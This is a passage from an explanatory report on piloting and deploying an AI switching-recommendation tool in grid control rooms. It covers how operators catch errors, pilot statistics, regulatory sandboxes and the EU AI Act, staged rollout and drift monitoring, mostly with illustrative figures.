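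These results do not mean that a grid operator should remove the person. Suppose, for illustration, that the switching tool alone chose a good action 95 times in 100, the control-room operator alone 90 times, and the two together 93 times. The combination would be worse than the tool alone, as in the two analyses, but better than the operator alone, which is what the control room has now. An average score also treats all mistakes alike, so an operator who wrongly rejects several money-saving actions but stops one that would have blacked out a city would score poorly despite having done the job well.

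The split in the results still matters when choosing who checks the AI. NERC suggests that AI could let less experienced staff do senior work, but this would put them in the same position in which the experiments found losses.

### Why people miss errors

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software raised no alert. The FirstEnergy operator made an error of omission in 2003 when he dismissed a neighbouring utility's telephone report because he had no alarm for it. The switching tool could cause either kind, but a count of approved and rejected recommendations would reveal only errors of commission.

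Both problems get worse when dangerous recommendations are rare. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, the pilot room would receive about seven dangerous ones a year. With ten control-room operators, each would see one about every 16 months, after roughly 1,000 good ones. Nobody stays equally suspicious for that long, especially when operators keep seeing that the tool is right.

Operators also learn from experience that rejecting a recommendation is usually a mistake. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, and an operator rejects 90% of the dangerous ones and only 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator would reject about 50 sound ones and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones, so fewer than one rejection in 50 would be justified. An operator who learns from these outcomes will reject less often and become more likely to approve a dangerous recommendation.

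Boredom adds to the problem. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, warn that monotonous tasks can give people too little to think about and so raise the risk of error, and they suggest at least partly automating such tasks. This is a sensible expert judgement based on long experience in control rooms, but an operator who used to search for switching actions and now approves 20 a day may only have exchanged one repetitive task for another.

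Too much work is a separate danger, and self-reports may not reveal it. In the ACAT trial, heart measurements pointed to higher workload with the tool in three scenarios, including the hardest, although the participant's own ratings hardly differed on average. TenneT's operators reported no workload, but their test had no storm or deadline. Viebahn and colleagues accept that stress might have changed their results.

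The effects of losing practice take longer to appear. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some tasks with serious consequences are so rare that a person may never perform one in their career, but must still be able to. A switching tool would add to the tasks that people rarely perform. Operators who search for switching actions by hand learn which lines share a load and which substations cause trouble, and they need that knowledge to judge a recommendation. Existing staff would gradually lose this knowledge, and people who joined after the tool arrived might never acquire it. The ACAT trial took three days and TenneT's took a few sessions, so neither could detect such a change.

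An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Suppose an AI tool shows that opening a switch will cut the flow on an overloaded line from 110% of its limit to 85%, with a map of the new flows. If the tool has the wrong open or closed status for another switch, the number and the map give the operator more reason to approve but no way to notice the error. An explanation that included a second source for each switch's status would be more useful.

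Suppliers tend to promise explanations that make recommendations auditable. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, describes an assistant from the AI4REALNET project whose explanations are meant to keep recommendations transparent and auditable. An auditable record helps an investigator after an accident, but it does not necessarily help an operator who has three minutes to decide. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust in ACAT. A company should want more than trust anyway, because an operator who trusts a tool more will approve more of its good recommendations and possibly more of its bad ones. None of the grid studies compared how often operators caught errors with and without explanations.

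### Which countermeasures have evidence

There is a strong logical case for giving operators independent data, but little experimental evidence that it helps. The ACAT participant could test any plan in a separate simulator, and in two scenarios he ran more checks when he had the tool's recommendation than when he did not. People will apparently use a second source if they distrust the first, at least while they are new to it. But nobody has compared operators who have a second source with operators who do not, so the invented company's plan to provide one for switch positions is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

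Operators are also often advised to state their own judgement before they see the tool's answer. This gives them something to compare the answer with, and any disagreement prompts a closer look. Laboratory work on high-stakes decisions offers some indirect support, since people relied less on an unreliable recommender when they had help assessing the situation themselves. The grid studies did not test this method, and it takes time. In the earlier example with a 15-minute limit, an operator who first spent two minutes forming a judgement would not have the separate study's result until minute 10.5, which is too late to start the fallback. The company could reasonably require a prior judgement in training and for switching planned for the next day, but not during an overload.

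Grid researchers have tested displaying uncertainty more than any other countermeasure, but only with a hypothetical operator. In the RTE competition, an agent's alarm effectively signalled low confidence, and the best agent gave no valid alarm before three of its eight failures. An operator who took the absence of a warning as a sign of safety would have been wrong all three times. GridOptions handles uncertainty by offering several plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Viebahn and colleagues say that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That may be true, but testing it would require including some bad plans.

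Trainers could also plant wrong recommendations in simulator sessions, so that operators experience failures that a reliable tool seldom produces. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing whether people detect and deal with poorer advice, but this remains a proposal. It is also unknown how long the effect would last once operators returned to a live tool that is nearly always right, so a company would have to repeat the sessions and track the results. It should never plant errors in the live tool, because any that an operator missed would reach the grid.

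Regular drills without the tool are meant to preserve skill. Cassiadoro and colleagues want every control-room tool to let staff take manual control if it malfunctions, which helps only if they still know what to do. In North America, the NERC training standard PER-005 already requires companies to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability and to verify that their staff can perform each one. A company could add finding a switching action by hand to that list. The grid studies don't indicate whether monthly or yearly drills would be enough. A company can start with a guess, record how long people take and how good their solutions are, and hold drills more often if either gets worse.

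### Measuring the catch rate in a simulator

A company that plants errors in training can count how many its operators catch. It should also count how many correct recommendations they reject, because an operator who rejects everything catches every error but makes the tool useless. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as following AI advice only when it is correct, or being able to tell correct advice from incorrect. It warns that researchers often confuse this with trust or with reliance in general. TenneT's trust score of 69 therefore doesn't show how many errors operators catch.

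The test needs a definition of a "wrong" recommendation before it begins. Wenskovitch and colleagues found this difficult because a grid problem usually has more than one good solution. A recommendation should not count as wrong merely because an expert would have chosen another. The invented company counts a recommendation as wrong if a full simulation with the true switch positions shows that following it would leave equipment outside its limits, break the N-1 rule or endanger a repair crew.

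Next, engineers write several scenarios for each type of error in the risk assessment, varying the lines and substations so that operators can't rely on memory. The ACAT participant solved one scenario from memory when he saw it again, which would invalidate a catch-rate test. Some sessions should reproduce a storm, with a deadline and other alarms to handle. Operators know that the training may contain errors, but not when or how many.

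Catching an error counts only if the operator does it in time. In the 15-minute example, that means before minute 10, when the fallback has to start. Afterwards, a trainer asks why the operator rejected the action. An operator who rejected a dangerous action because it looked expensive was right only by luck, so the company should record that result separately. It should also keep individual results from managers who decide on pay or promotion, or staff will learn to reject anything doubtful during tests.

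Control rooms have few operators, which limits the size of any test of whether they catch AI errors. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study in a simulated chemical plant, had 92 participants in four groups, one of which had AI support. Their average age was 25, and most had trained in chemical engineering. A grid operator can't find 92 spare control-room operators, and TenneT's tool had only eight users, so each participant in a test has to face several AI errors.

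Suppose 12 operators each receive 25 recommendations over several sessions, of which five are wrong. The table gives invented results.

| Type of error | Shown | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action pushes voltage too low | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar combination of lines out of service | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| False switch position | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All errors | 60 | 48 | 80% |

The operators also reject 24 of the 240 sound recommendations, or 10%.

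The overall rate of 80% is imprecise, partly because the 60 trials are not independent. A careful person tends to catch several errors and a careless one to miss several. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 88%. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, they carry about as much information as 33 independent trials, and the interval widens to between 64% and 90%. Even if the operators had caught all 60 errors, a true miss rate of about 5% would still be possible.

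The mix of errors matters more than the sample size. In the earlier risk estimate, a tenth of the dangerous recommendations came from false switch positions. The conventional contingency analysis could not detect these, but it caught 99% of the rest. Out of 1,000 dangerous recommendations, 109 would reach the operator, 100 of them with a false switch position. With the catch rates in the table, operators would stop about 68 of the 109, or 62%. The simulator's 80% is too high because the simulator gave each type of error equal weight, whereas the contingency analysis removes most of the errors that operators catch easily.

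Even 62% is probably optimistic. In the simulator, one recommendation in five was wrong, compared with one in 1,000 in the example, and people look harder for errors when they expect them. The company can't reproduce the real rate, because each operator would need weeks of simulation to see a single error, but it can run a second set of sessions with one error in 20. If the catch rate falls noticeably, the company should assume that it would fall further in live operation.

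The company can do more to improve the weakest result in the table than any of the others. Before the pilot, its engineers could display a current measurement next to every switch position that a recommendation depends on, then repeat the test with new errors. If operators still missed many false positions, the company would have to stop counting their approval as a safeguard against that error. Separate software would then have to block any recommendation where the switch positions and measurements disagree.

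## Running a pilot and knowing what it shows

Simulator tests measure how well control-room operators catch errors that engineers have planted, but not how often the switching tool would make dangerous recommendations in normal use. A dangerous recommendation is one that would count as wrong in the simulator tests. To measure how often this happens, the invented company runs a pilot, which is a trial limited in place, time, users or authority. The company increases the tool's influence in five stages and tries to find as many faults as it can before anyone acts on the tool's advice.

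### From replay to live advice

Engineers begin by replaying data from past events, such as last winter's storms, and studying what the tool recommends. This is inexpensive and harms nobody, but it is easy to do badly. If staff later corrected a false switch position in the archive, the tool will receive more accurate data than the operators had at the time, so the engineers need the data as they first arrived. They also have to keep the replayed events out of the training data, or the tool may repeat an answer it has learned. The archive records only what followed from the action the operator took, so engineers have to simulate the effects of any other action.

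In the second stage, operators use the tool in a simulator, which can present emergencies that the archive lacks. The results depend on how closely the simulated grid resembles the real one. *Call for input AI Technical Sandbox*, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's response to Ofgem, recommends access to representative energy system data, possibly through existing digital twins (computer models kept in step with real equipment). *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) lists data quality and model validation among the challenges that grid companies still have to address. A simulated substation also tends to send its readings on time and in the right format, which a real one may not.

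The next stage is shadow mode, in which the tool runs on live data but its output cannot influence operation. Its recommendations go to engineers rather than control-room operators. This is the first stage that exposes the tool to the late readings, failed meters and unplanned outages of the present grid. Engineers check each recommendation with a full simulation that uses the true switch positions. Ofgem suggests independent comparisons of this kind, using a digital twin, a different AI component or conventional software. Agreement with the operator is a poor measure of the tool, because both may be wrong, and two different actions may both be safe.

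Shadow mode can fail when someone tries to help. If an engineer reviewing the tool's output notices an overload that the control room seems to have missed, the engineer should confirm the problem in the ordinary systems and telephone the control room as any colleague would. The engineer should also log the call, because the tool has now influenced operation.

Shadow mode also does not test how the tool performs after its own advice is followed. If it recommends opening a switch at 10:00 and the operator solves the problem another way, its 10:05 recommendation starts from the operator's solution. A tool whose second action would undo its first could therefore pass months of shadow mode. Engineers can look for this fault in the simulator by applying the tool's recommendations for several hours at a time.

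In the fourth stage, a few trained operators receive the tool's advice and may act on it, at first on weekday shifts with a project engineer in the room. The company learns how the tool fits into the job, including what happens when an operator who has the tool hands over to one who doesn't. But the engineer's presence makes the results look better than they will be on night shifts, when operators have no one to ask.

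Finally, every shift in one control room uses the tool for an approved list of switches. An action that relieves a line inside the pilot area could overload a line outside it, so the tool's calculations have to include the neighbouring network, and the neighbouring control rooms need to know about the trial.

### Why a small pilot can cause a large blackout

A pilot in one room gives the tool fewer chances to cause harm than routine use in all 12 rooms. But it does not limit the harm from any single mistake, because all the rooms operate parts of the same grid. The 2003 blackout spread from one company's lines. At the earlier illustrative rate of one dangerous action in 10,000 recommendations, a year of live advice in one room would lead to 0.73 dangerous actions on average, with a 52% chance of at least one. The real rate may be highest at the start, before anyone has found the tool's faults.

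Staff may also come to depend on a tool that isn't ready, as MISO did with its unfinished monitoring programs in 2003.

During the pilot, the company can save effort on work that grows with the number of users. It can train ten operators instead of everyone, and put off connecting the tool to the systems in the other 11 control rooms. Engineers can check each recommendation individually instead of building automatic monitoring. At 15 minutes each, 20 recommendations a day take five hours to check, which is manageable for one room, but 12 rooms would need 60 hours a day. Four controls have to be as strong in the pilot as they would be later.

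| Control | Why the pilot needs it in full |
|---|---|
| Security | An attacker could use a trial server with access to live data as a way into the control system, even in shadow mode. Replay files also reveal the grid's weak points. |
| Authority to refuse | An operator who feels obliged to make the trial succeed is a poor check on the tool. |
| Fallback | The tool may fail or be withdrawn at any moment, so the company must keep enough staff to search for switching actions by hand. |
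| Records | Without the original inputs, software version, recommendation, decision and later verdict, nobody can work out what the pilot showed. |

### What regulators offer

A British grid operator can discuss its plans with the regulator before trying an AI tool on the grid. Ofgem runs the AI Reg Lab, a table-top exercise in which a company talks through a real or hypothetical use of AI with an independent panel of AI and regulatory experts. The discussion might reveal a licence condition the company had overlooked. But nobody runs the software, so the exercise produces no evidence about error rates. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), which summarises the July session, states that taking part does not imply authorisation or endorsement.

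Ofgem is also setting up an AI technical sandbox, where companies will run their software on agreed data, away from live systems. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), published on 3 June, confirms that the sandbox will be a 12-month pilot. Ofgem plans to publish guidance for participants in autumn 2026, open applications late that autumn and begin testing in early 2027. In October 2026, a grid operator can therefore prepare an application but cannot yet test anything in the sandbox. Ofgem expects to publish the lessons by the end of 2027. The June decision supersedes Ofgem's general web page, *Artificial intelligence*, which describes the sandbox as still under consideration.

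The lead applicant must be a licensee, a market participant or an operator of essential services. A software supplier can join as a partner, and the lead applicant is accountable for the project. Some of the 32 consultation respondents wanted to let start-ups lead, but Ofgem kept the restriction for the pilot so that a regulated or closely related company is responsible for each test. Participants will have to agree success criteria and document their methods and results.

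The sandbox would suit the replay and simulator stages, especially because participants may use synthetic data to represent rare events. It cannot replace shadow mode, because respondents stressed the importance of seeing how AI behaves in real operating conditions, which a sandbox separate from live systems can only approximate. As with the Reg Lab, taking part doesn't amount to approval. For live trials, Ofgem has an Energy Regulation Sandbox that can relax certain rules, but the switching tool doesn't need it, since a trial should not require an exemption from the N-1 rule.

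In the European Union, whether the AI Act applies to a pilot depends on the pilot's stage. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service. This exemption covers replay and simulator tests but not testing in real-world conditions. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains that Article 60 lets providers run real-world tests of systems listed in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, if they meet certain conditions. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, reports that the 2026 amendments extended this option beyond Annex III.

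Under Article 60, the provider submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. The test may start once the authority approves the plan, or after 30 days without an answer, unless national law requires an explicit decision. It may last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output, and the provider remains liable for any damage. Live advice from the switching tool would clearly be a real-world test. Shadow mode probably is too, even though its output affects nobody, because it takes place outside a laboratory or simulation. The article will matter most for pilots that run after 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin.

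People who take part in the test must also give informed consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the requirement to explain the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it might cause, before they agree. Control-room operators who receive the advice are participants, so the company should let them decline without any effect on their pay or shifts. It is less clear whether customers count as participants. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* gives the possible consequences for individuals as the reason for these guarantees, and a blackout would affect customers, but a grid operator cannot ask 40,000 households for permission before testing a switch. The requirement that people can disregard the system's output protects customers more than consent does.

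### What a clean record proves

Suppose engineers check all n of the tool's recommendations and find none dangerous. The true rate of dangerous recommendations, p, could still be above zero. If each recommendation is an independent trial, the chance of finding none dangerous is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

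| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Days in one room, at 20 a day | Days in 12 rooms, at 240 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 125 |

A pilot that runs for 150 days in one room without a dangerous recommendation therefore supports a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A rate just below that would still mean about 88 dangerous recommendations a year across 12 rooms, and operators or other safeguards would have to stop every one. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 in a single room would take more than four years, and Article 60 allows only one.

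Judging by the last column, a better plan would be to run the tool in shadow mode in all 12 rooms, which the company could do because nobody acts on the output in that mode. It could then collect 30,000 trials in about four months. It would have to automate the first round of checking, and the trials would still cover only one season.

The calculation assumes that engineers recognise every dangerous recommendation. If they recognise only 80%, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), and 3,000 apparently clean trials rule out only rates above 1 in 800. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. If the supplier updates the model on day 100, the first 2,000 trials were of a version that the company no longer uses. The company should freeze the version throughout the count or restart the count after each update.

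A pilot's result may not stay valid for long, even if the software doesn't change. Ofgem warns that an AI component and its surroundings are likely to change through ageing, altered signal timing or growing trust among staff.

### Storms, repeated situations and simulated events

The 3,000 trials are also unevenly spread across grid conditions. If only 60 of them fall in stressed conditions, such as storms or major repairs, the upper bound for those conditions is 3/60, or 5%. A tool that gave dangerous advice once in every 50 recommendations in stressed conditions, when a mistake would matter most, would still have a 30% chance of giving none in those 60 trials. The company should report the results for calm and stressed conditions separately.

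Recommendations made close together are seldom independent. While a line is out for repair, the tool may be given much the same problem all day and return much the same answer. If that answer is safe, the company records 20 successes but has tested little more than one situation. If recommendations on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, each day's 20 provide about as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or roughly four, independent trials. The 3,000 recommendations then count as about 625 trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. If all 20 always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 150 independent trials and the bound would be 1 in 50.

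More days help with this problem, but some conditions are too rare to wait for. Suppose that once in 5,000 recommendations, two particular lines are out of service while a nearby switch reports the wrong position. A pilot of 3,000 recommendations has a 55% chance of never including this situation. Engineers can create 1,000 versions of it in the simulator, with different demand, wind and power station output. If the tool makes a dangerous recommendation in 30 of them, its failure rate in this situation is 3%. Multiplying that by how often the situation occurs gives six dangerous recommendations per million, or about one every two years across 12 rooms. The engineers can then decide whether to correct the fault or stop the tool from making recommendations when both lines are out.

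This estimate could be wrong because the frequency of once in 5,000 comes from past records, which may contain only one or two examples, and because the simulator may be inaccurate. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the simulator's errors. Engineers should use some of the runs to search for failures, as the organisers of the RTE competition did with their automated opponent. A failure found this way reveals a fault, but the share of these runs that fail does not estimate how often the tool would fail in service, because the search favours difficult cases.

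### How the choice of site, users and season misleads

A large pilot can still mislead if its conditions are unusually favourable. A project team may sensibly pick the control room with the newest telemetry because installation is easier there. Suppose one switch reading in 10,000 is false in that room, compared with one in 2,000 in the oldest room. The tool would receive false readings five times as often in the oldest room, and no amount of extra testing in the newest would show how well it performs under those conditions.

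Running the pilot in the control room with the worst problem inflates the estimate of the tool's benefit. Suppose a room normally spends £4 million a year on relieving overloads but spent £6 million last year because of unusual repairs. Its costs would probably fall this year even without the tool. If they drop to £4.2 million with it, the project team could claim a 30% saving, although the room spent slightly more than in a normal year.

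A fairer comparison would randomly decide each morning, during the live stages, whether operators have the tool that day. Over many days, weather and repairs would affect the days with and without the tool about equally. The days without it would also keep operators in practice. The drawback is that the pilot would take longer, because half the days produce no live recommendations and costs vary so much from day to day that a modest saving may take months to detect.

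The choice of users can make the tool look safer than it is. Volunteers tend to be curious about new software and patient with its faults, so they may catch a bad recommendation that a tired or uninterested colleague would approve. Assigning people by the normal shift rota would address this, but the consent requirement makes that difficult in the EU, since those who decline are likely to include the sceptics. The company can report how many declined and invite them to the simulator sessions, where their objections may reveal faults that the volunteers have learned to work around.

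Season matters for similar reasons. A 150-day pilot that starts on 1 April ends on 28 August, so in Britain it would miss the winter storms and the highest demand. In Texas it would include the summer heat but no winter freeze. The company should choose dates that include the conditions that strain its grid most, even if that delays the start.

### Criteria fixed in advance

The company writes down its criteria before shadow mode begins, because after a year's work and a public announcement a project team can find a reason to excuse almost any bad result. It gives a copy to the independent engineer who reviewed the risk assessment. The company has to choose the numbers itself, because Ofgem's existing guidance sets no minimum number of trials. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) asked the industry about gaps in assuring AI in operational environments, and its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy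 sector* proposes good practice guidance. The figures below are illustrative.

| Measure | Proceed | Extend | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations in shadow mode | None in 3,500 | One; run 1,700 more after the first 3,500 | Two |
| Stressed conditions | At least 60 live recommendations and 3,000 simulated ones, none dangerous | Too few live ones; continue into the next stormy season | A dangerous one in simulation; no use in those conditions |
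| Operators' catch rate for false switch positions, in the simulator | At least 90% | 75–90%; improve the display and retest | Below 75%; no live advice |
| Safety during live advice | No approved action leaves the grid insecure | Does not apply | One such action, or a security breach |
| Cost of relieving overloads | Clearly lower on days with the tool | Too close to call | No saving after one extension |

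The first row requires 3,500 clean trials rather than 3,000 because the company wants to be able to extend the pilot after one failure, meaning one dangerous recommendation. Suppose it planned 3,000 trials and, after one failure, continued until the usual bound for one failure fell below 1 in 1,000, which would take 1,744 more clean trials. A tool with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 could then pass with either no failures in the first 3,000 trials or one failure followed by a clean extension. Its chance of passing would be 7.6% instead of 5%. Starting with 3,500 trials and requiring 1,700 more clean ones after a single failure keeps that chance just under 5%.

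The extension also makes the test fairer to a good tool. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the tool has a 70% chance of getting through the first 3,500 trials without a failure, and a 91% chance of passing once the extension is included. In one room, the first 3,500 trials would take 175 days and the extension 85. Extending the pilot because there were too few storms raises no such statistical problem, since the reason is unrelated to the tool's performance.

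The extension applies only if the company doesn't change the software. Engineers will usually prefer to correct a dangerous fault, which creates a new version and resets the count to zero. But if a company keeps correcting and retesting, a version will eventually pass by luck. If ten successive versions all had a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. The invented company allows three versions and then goes back to the comparison with conventional software.

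While the tool is giving live advice, the shift manager can suspend it at once without asking the project team. Only the head of operations can restart it, after the independent engineer has agreed that the cause is understood. A suspension doesn't count against the shift manager even if the alarm turns out to be false, because losing a few days of data does much less harm than hesitating to suspend the tool.

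## Moving from a pilot to wide deployment

Suppose the switching tool meets all the pilot's criteria, and the hypothetical company wants to deploy it widely, with routine use in all 12 of its control rooms. The pilot's evidence comes from one room, where a few trained operators used one version of the software and engineers checked every recommendation. Few of those conditions will hold in the other 11 rooms.

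### Twelve rooms and less attention

The pilot could show only that fewer than about one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, so the company plans for one in 1,000. The table shows the consequences, using illustrative catch rates.

| | Pilot room | 12 rooms | 12 rooms, operators less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a year | 7,300 | 87,600 | 87,600 |
| Dangerous ones | 7.3 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
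| Share that operators catch | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Dangerous ones that operators approve | 0.73 | 8.8 | 35 |

The calculation leaves out the conventional contingency analysis, which would stop some of these actions. Adding 11 control rooms multiplies the number of dangerous approvals by 12. Operators also now miss 40% of the dangerous recommendations instead of 10%, which multiplies the number by another four.

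A drop of that size is plausible. In the simulator example, operators caught only 60% of the errors caused by false switch positions. The pilot's operators also knew the tool was on trial and at first had a project engineer in the room. Operators elsewhere will receive a product that has already passed its tests.

To keep the number of dangerous recommendations that operators miss across all 12 rooms at the pilot's 0.73 a year, operators would have to catch 99.2% of them, or the tool would have to make no more than one dangerous recommendation in 12,000. The company could test for that lower rate by running the tool in shadow mode in every room until it had made 36,000 recommendations with no dangerous ones, which would take 150 days. But with the same-day correlation assumed for the pilot, those 36,000 are equivalent to about 7,500 independent trials, which rule out only rates above one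 in 2,500. Counting safe recommendations therefore can't justify wide deployment by itself, and the company also needs controls that limit the damage from an error.

The rooms also differ. Suppose three of them have old telemetry and produce dangerous recommendations five times as often as the other nine. The yearly total would then double from 88 to 175, with 63% coming from those three rooms. A company-wide average would hide this, so engineers should report each room's figures separately. Ofgem drew a related lesson from a panel discussion about AI in investment decisions: AI can amplify the effect of poor data, so companies should set data standards, assign ownership and validate the data before deployment. In the EU, this is partly a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the AI Act's rules for deployers, requires them to ensure that the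 input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

A pilot in one room also can't show how several copies of the tool affect each other. To relieve a line, one copy might recommend pushing current into the neighbouring area, where another copy recommends pushing it back. During the pilot, the neighbouring operators worked without the tool and could telephone to ask what was happening. Engineers can test for this problem by running all 12 copies together in the simulator.

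### The same mistake in every room

The calculation so far treats dangerous approvals as independent events. If 8.8 of them occurred at random over a year, two would fall within an hour of each other about once a century. That estimate offers no reassurance about common-mode failures, in which one cause makes several systems or sites fail at the same time.

Suppose an update to the company's network data sets the hot-weather limit too high for a common type of line. On the first hot afternoon, the tool in each room recommends sending more current through one of these lines. The separate study and the operator's display use the same data, so every check looks normal and all 12 operators approve. Protection equipment then disconnects the overloaded lines, which cuts off 200 MW of generation per room, or 2,400 MW in total. The grid holds 1,800 MW of reserve (an illustrative figure), enough to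 cover the largest single loss expected. This leaves a shortfall of 600 MW, and operators may have to disconnect customers.

Having 12 people approve the actions gives some protection, but only if they can see different evidence. Each missed error would lose 200 MW, so at least ers ten operators would have to miss it to exceed the reserve. If each had an independent 60% chance of catching the error, the chance of that happening would be only 0.3%. But if they all see the same wrong limit, they may all miss it.

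The N-1 rule doesn't cover this case, because data files are not among the components it includes. The company could hold another 600 MW of reserve, but at an illustrative price of £10 per megawatt per hour, that would cost about £53 million a year. Staggering updates is much cheaper. If only six rooms receive a new version of the software or data, a fault in that version can cause the loss of at most 1,200 MW, which leaves 600 MW of reserve for anything else that goes wrong.

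The other six rooms get the new version after three months without a fault. After that, all 12 rooms share any error that those three months did not reveal, and staggering the update does not protect them from errors already in the old version. The company therefore adds a simple conventional program to limit the effect of a fault. The program totals the generation that depends on lines affected by the tool's actions in the last half-hour, and holds back further recommendations before the total passes 1,200 MW. This works even when nobody knows what the fault is. In a bad storm, the program will also hold back some useful recommendations, and the rooms that would have received them will have to use the fallback.

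### Approval gates

The company divides the rollout into stages, with an approval gate before each one. At each gate, somebody must decide, based on stated evidence, whether to give the tool more influence.

| Gate | What it allows | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shadow mode in all 12 rooms | The pilot's criteria met; switch positions in every room compared with measurements | Head of operations |
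| 2 | Live advice in three rooms, including the one with the oldest telemetry | 150 days of shadow mode, with acceptable results in each room; simulator tests of the operators who will use it | Head of operations |
| 3 | Live advice in six rooms | Six months of live use that include a stormy season; a catch rate no lower than in the pilot; a successful return to the previous version | Head of operations, if the independent engineer agrees |
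| 4 | Live advice in all 12 rooms | Six more months of live use; a working cap on combined losses; a drill with the tool withdrawn everywhere | The board |

The board decides at the last gate because the worst credible outcome is now that 12 wrong actions at once exceed the reserve for the whole grid. For the same reason, the independent engineer raises the tool from tier 3 to tier 4 before gate 4, and the company must complete that tier's fuller assessment.

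*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries, supports this cautious order. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a grid's SCADA system. The guidance recommends testing on dedicated infrastructure, then on realistic systems outside live operation, and only then in production. It is voluntary and covers every kind of critical infrastructure, so it does not specify how many control rooms or months a grid operator needs. Several security vendors contributed to it, though its main recommendations would make sense without their involvement.

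Evidence about human oversight has to describe what happens on each shift. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight under Article 26. They need a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. At the invented company, the shift manager in every room can suspend the tool, so gate 4 requires evidence that every shift manager knows how to do this, including those who work only nights.

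### Monitoring for drift

The tool may become less accurate after it has passed every gate, as the grid, the weather or the data move away from what its model learned in training. This is called drift. Grids change quickly. Xinhua reports that renewable generation in Britain rose by 5.9% in 2025 to a record 153 terawatt-hours, so a model trained on 2024 data already faces different power flows.

Drift is fairly easy to see in a forecast, because the actual outcome arrives within hours or days. It is harder to see in the switching tool, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose separate software checks every recommendation afterwards. If one in 1,000 recommendations were dangerous, it would find about 7.3 a month across the 12 rooms. If the company raised an alarm whenever a month's count reached 14, it would have a false alarm about once in five years. If the true rate doubled, the alarm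 would have a 60% chance of going off in any given month.

Wide deployment makes drift easier to detect, because 12 control rooms collect as much evidence in a month as one room would in a year. But a safer tool is harder to monitor, because it makes fewer dangerous recommendations. If one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous, even 12 rooms would need ten months to collect enough evidence. The company should investigate every dangerous recommendation it finds, but it also needs signs of drift that appear sooner.

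The best early sign of a problem is a difference between the power flow the tool predicted and the metered flow after the switch moves, because engineers can compare the two after every approved action. They can also track how many recommendations involve combinations of disconnected lines that were absent from the training data. CISA's example of a monitoring system uses statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that flags values outside their usual range.

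Some of these warnings will be false alarms. The company checks five measures in each of 12 rooms every day, or 60 in total. If each measure raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, engineers will receive about 22 false alarms a year. If real drift occurs twice a year, only about one alarm in 12 is real, and staff may stop taking them seriously. For this reason, CISA advises companies to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. The invented company starts a full investigation only when two measures raise an alarm in the same week.

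Engineers should always compare the tool's current performance with its performance at approval. If they compare each month only with the month before, accuracy can fall a little every month without raising an alarm. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to compare this winter with the last one, so the company keeps its logs for at least two years.

### Retrained models and other changes

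The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. CISA recommends continuously updating models with new operational data and validating them in simulation before deployment. These two practices are in tension because retraining resets the model's count of clean recommendations. A company that retrained every month would always be running a model with almost no track record.

Change control, the rules for testing and approving any alteration, has to cover retraining. A hypothetical grid company, for example, retrains its model at most twice a year unless drift requires an earlier update. It runs the new version in shadow mode beside the current one for 30 days, so that both process the same 7,200 situations. If they agree on 97% of them, engineers can concentrate on the 216 disagreements. Checking those at 15 minutes each takes 54 hours, compared with 1,800 hours for the whole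 set. Agreement does not prove that either version is right, so engineers also check a random sample of the other cases. The new version must then pass a test on every situation in which an earlier version made a dangerous recommendation.

Some changes need less work than this. A new colour on the display needs a short test with operators. A new line rating needs an independent check of the number and a staggered release, because a wrong rating caused the common-mode failure in the example. If the supplier adds a new kind of action, such as changing transformer settings, the company has to repeat the risk assessment and go back to the first gate.

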